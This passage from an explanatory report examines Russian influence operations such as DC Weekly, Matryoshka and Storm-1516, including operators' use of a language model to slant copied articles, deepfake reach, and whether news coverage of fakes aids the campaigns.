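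The site filled its pages with other outlets' articles to look genuine. Its operators copied them almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite them with a pro-Russian or pro-Republican slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a note that an article "favors Republicans and Trump".

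The researchers compared the site's articles from before and after the change. After it, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Reading an article from either period made people agree more with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

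DC Weekly's operators may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The survey also measured people's agreement with an article right after they read it, not how they voted. Still, the result fits Matryoshka's behaviour in 2026, when it released scores of clips from a few scripts. AI let its operators make many videos cheaply but did not bring them real followers.

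*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most of the synthetic images in that campaign came from little-known accounts and reached few people. Highly realistic fabricated images were rare but drew more engagement than most other political images. One convincing fake like the Talarico accusation could therefore matter more than dozens of crude celebrity clips.

### Fact-checkers and the press as the target

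Matryoshka's operators may be trying to use up fact-checkers' time and get newspapers to write about Russian fakes, rather than to persuade voters directly. If so, reaching only a few thousand real viewers would not mean the campaign had failed.

The network's practice of sending its own fakes to fact-checkers supports this, since it makes little sense if the aim is to deceive voters quietly. VIGINUM came to a similar view in 2024. CheckFirst counted nearly 600 items in its 2025 report on Operation Overload. Fact-checkers cannot thoroughly investigate them all, and each investigation takes time away from other work.

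The inflated view counts and the leaked files on Storm-1516's campaigns are also consistent with the idea that the campaign wants its fakes debunked. High view counts make a fake look worth debunking, and the files recorded how widely the debunks had circulated. Whoever commissioned those reports apparently regarded a debunk as a sign of success, or at least as something worth counting.

The theory that the operators only wanted press coverage fits Storm-1516's attacks on Senate candidates less well, because they would not have needed to research Talarico's career and prepare an account a month ahead just to get coverage. They may have wanted both to get coverage and to influence voters, since a story that the press debunks also reaches voters who never saw the video.

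A third possible aim is to spread general distrust. NPR described Russia's goals as deepening divisions, eroding confidence in democracy and undermining American support for Ukraine. Vote totals for Talarico or Brown would not show whether Russia achieved any of these.

### Whether reporting the fakes helps Russia

If the network's aim is attention, journalists who expose the videos may be helping it. Many more people must have learned of the celebrity clips from the news than from Matryoshka's accounts, and RTL described the same pattern with the fakes about French presidential candidates.

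Coverage can also make Russia look more powerful than it is. Eady and colleagues found no sign that Russia's social media posts changed votes in 2016, but they suggest that Russia may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Years of argument over whether Russia had decided the election gave people a reason to distrust the result, and the researchers think this may have made some Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

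Frequent warnings about deepfakes may also make people doubt real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less willing to trust a real video of a confession. A politician caught on camera could exploit this doubt by calling the recording a fake. The researchers recommend avoiding general warnings and labelling a video as a deepfake only when it is certain to be one.

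The case for reporting on a fake is strongest once it has spread. By the time Lead Stories published Zyon Lewis's denial, the accusation made in his name had hundreds of thousands of views. If no one had reported that it was fake, Talarico and Lewis would have had no defence, and anyone who searched for the story would have found only the false version. In the warning experiments, telling people that a particular video was fake reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

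Deciding whether to report on the celebrity clips was harder in early September, because so few people had reacted to them. But researchers and platforms need to know about a network before it succeeds, and MS NOW told its audience how little engagement the posts had. The Insider warned readers without linking to the posts, which avoided giving Matryoshka extra views. Bloomberg's October article went further by making the faked popularity its main subject, so its readers would learn about the Russian operation and also that most of its apparent audience was fake.
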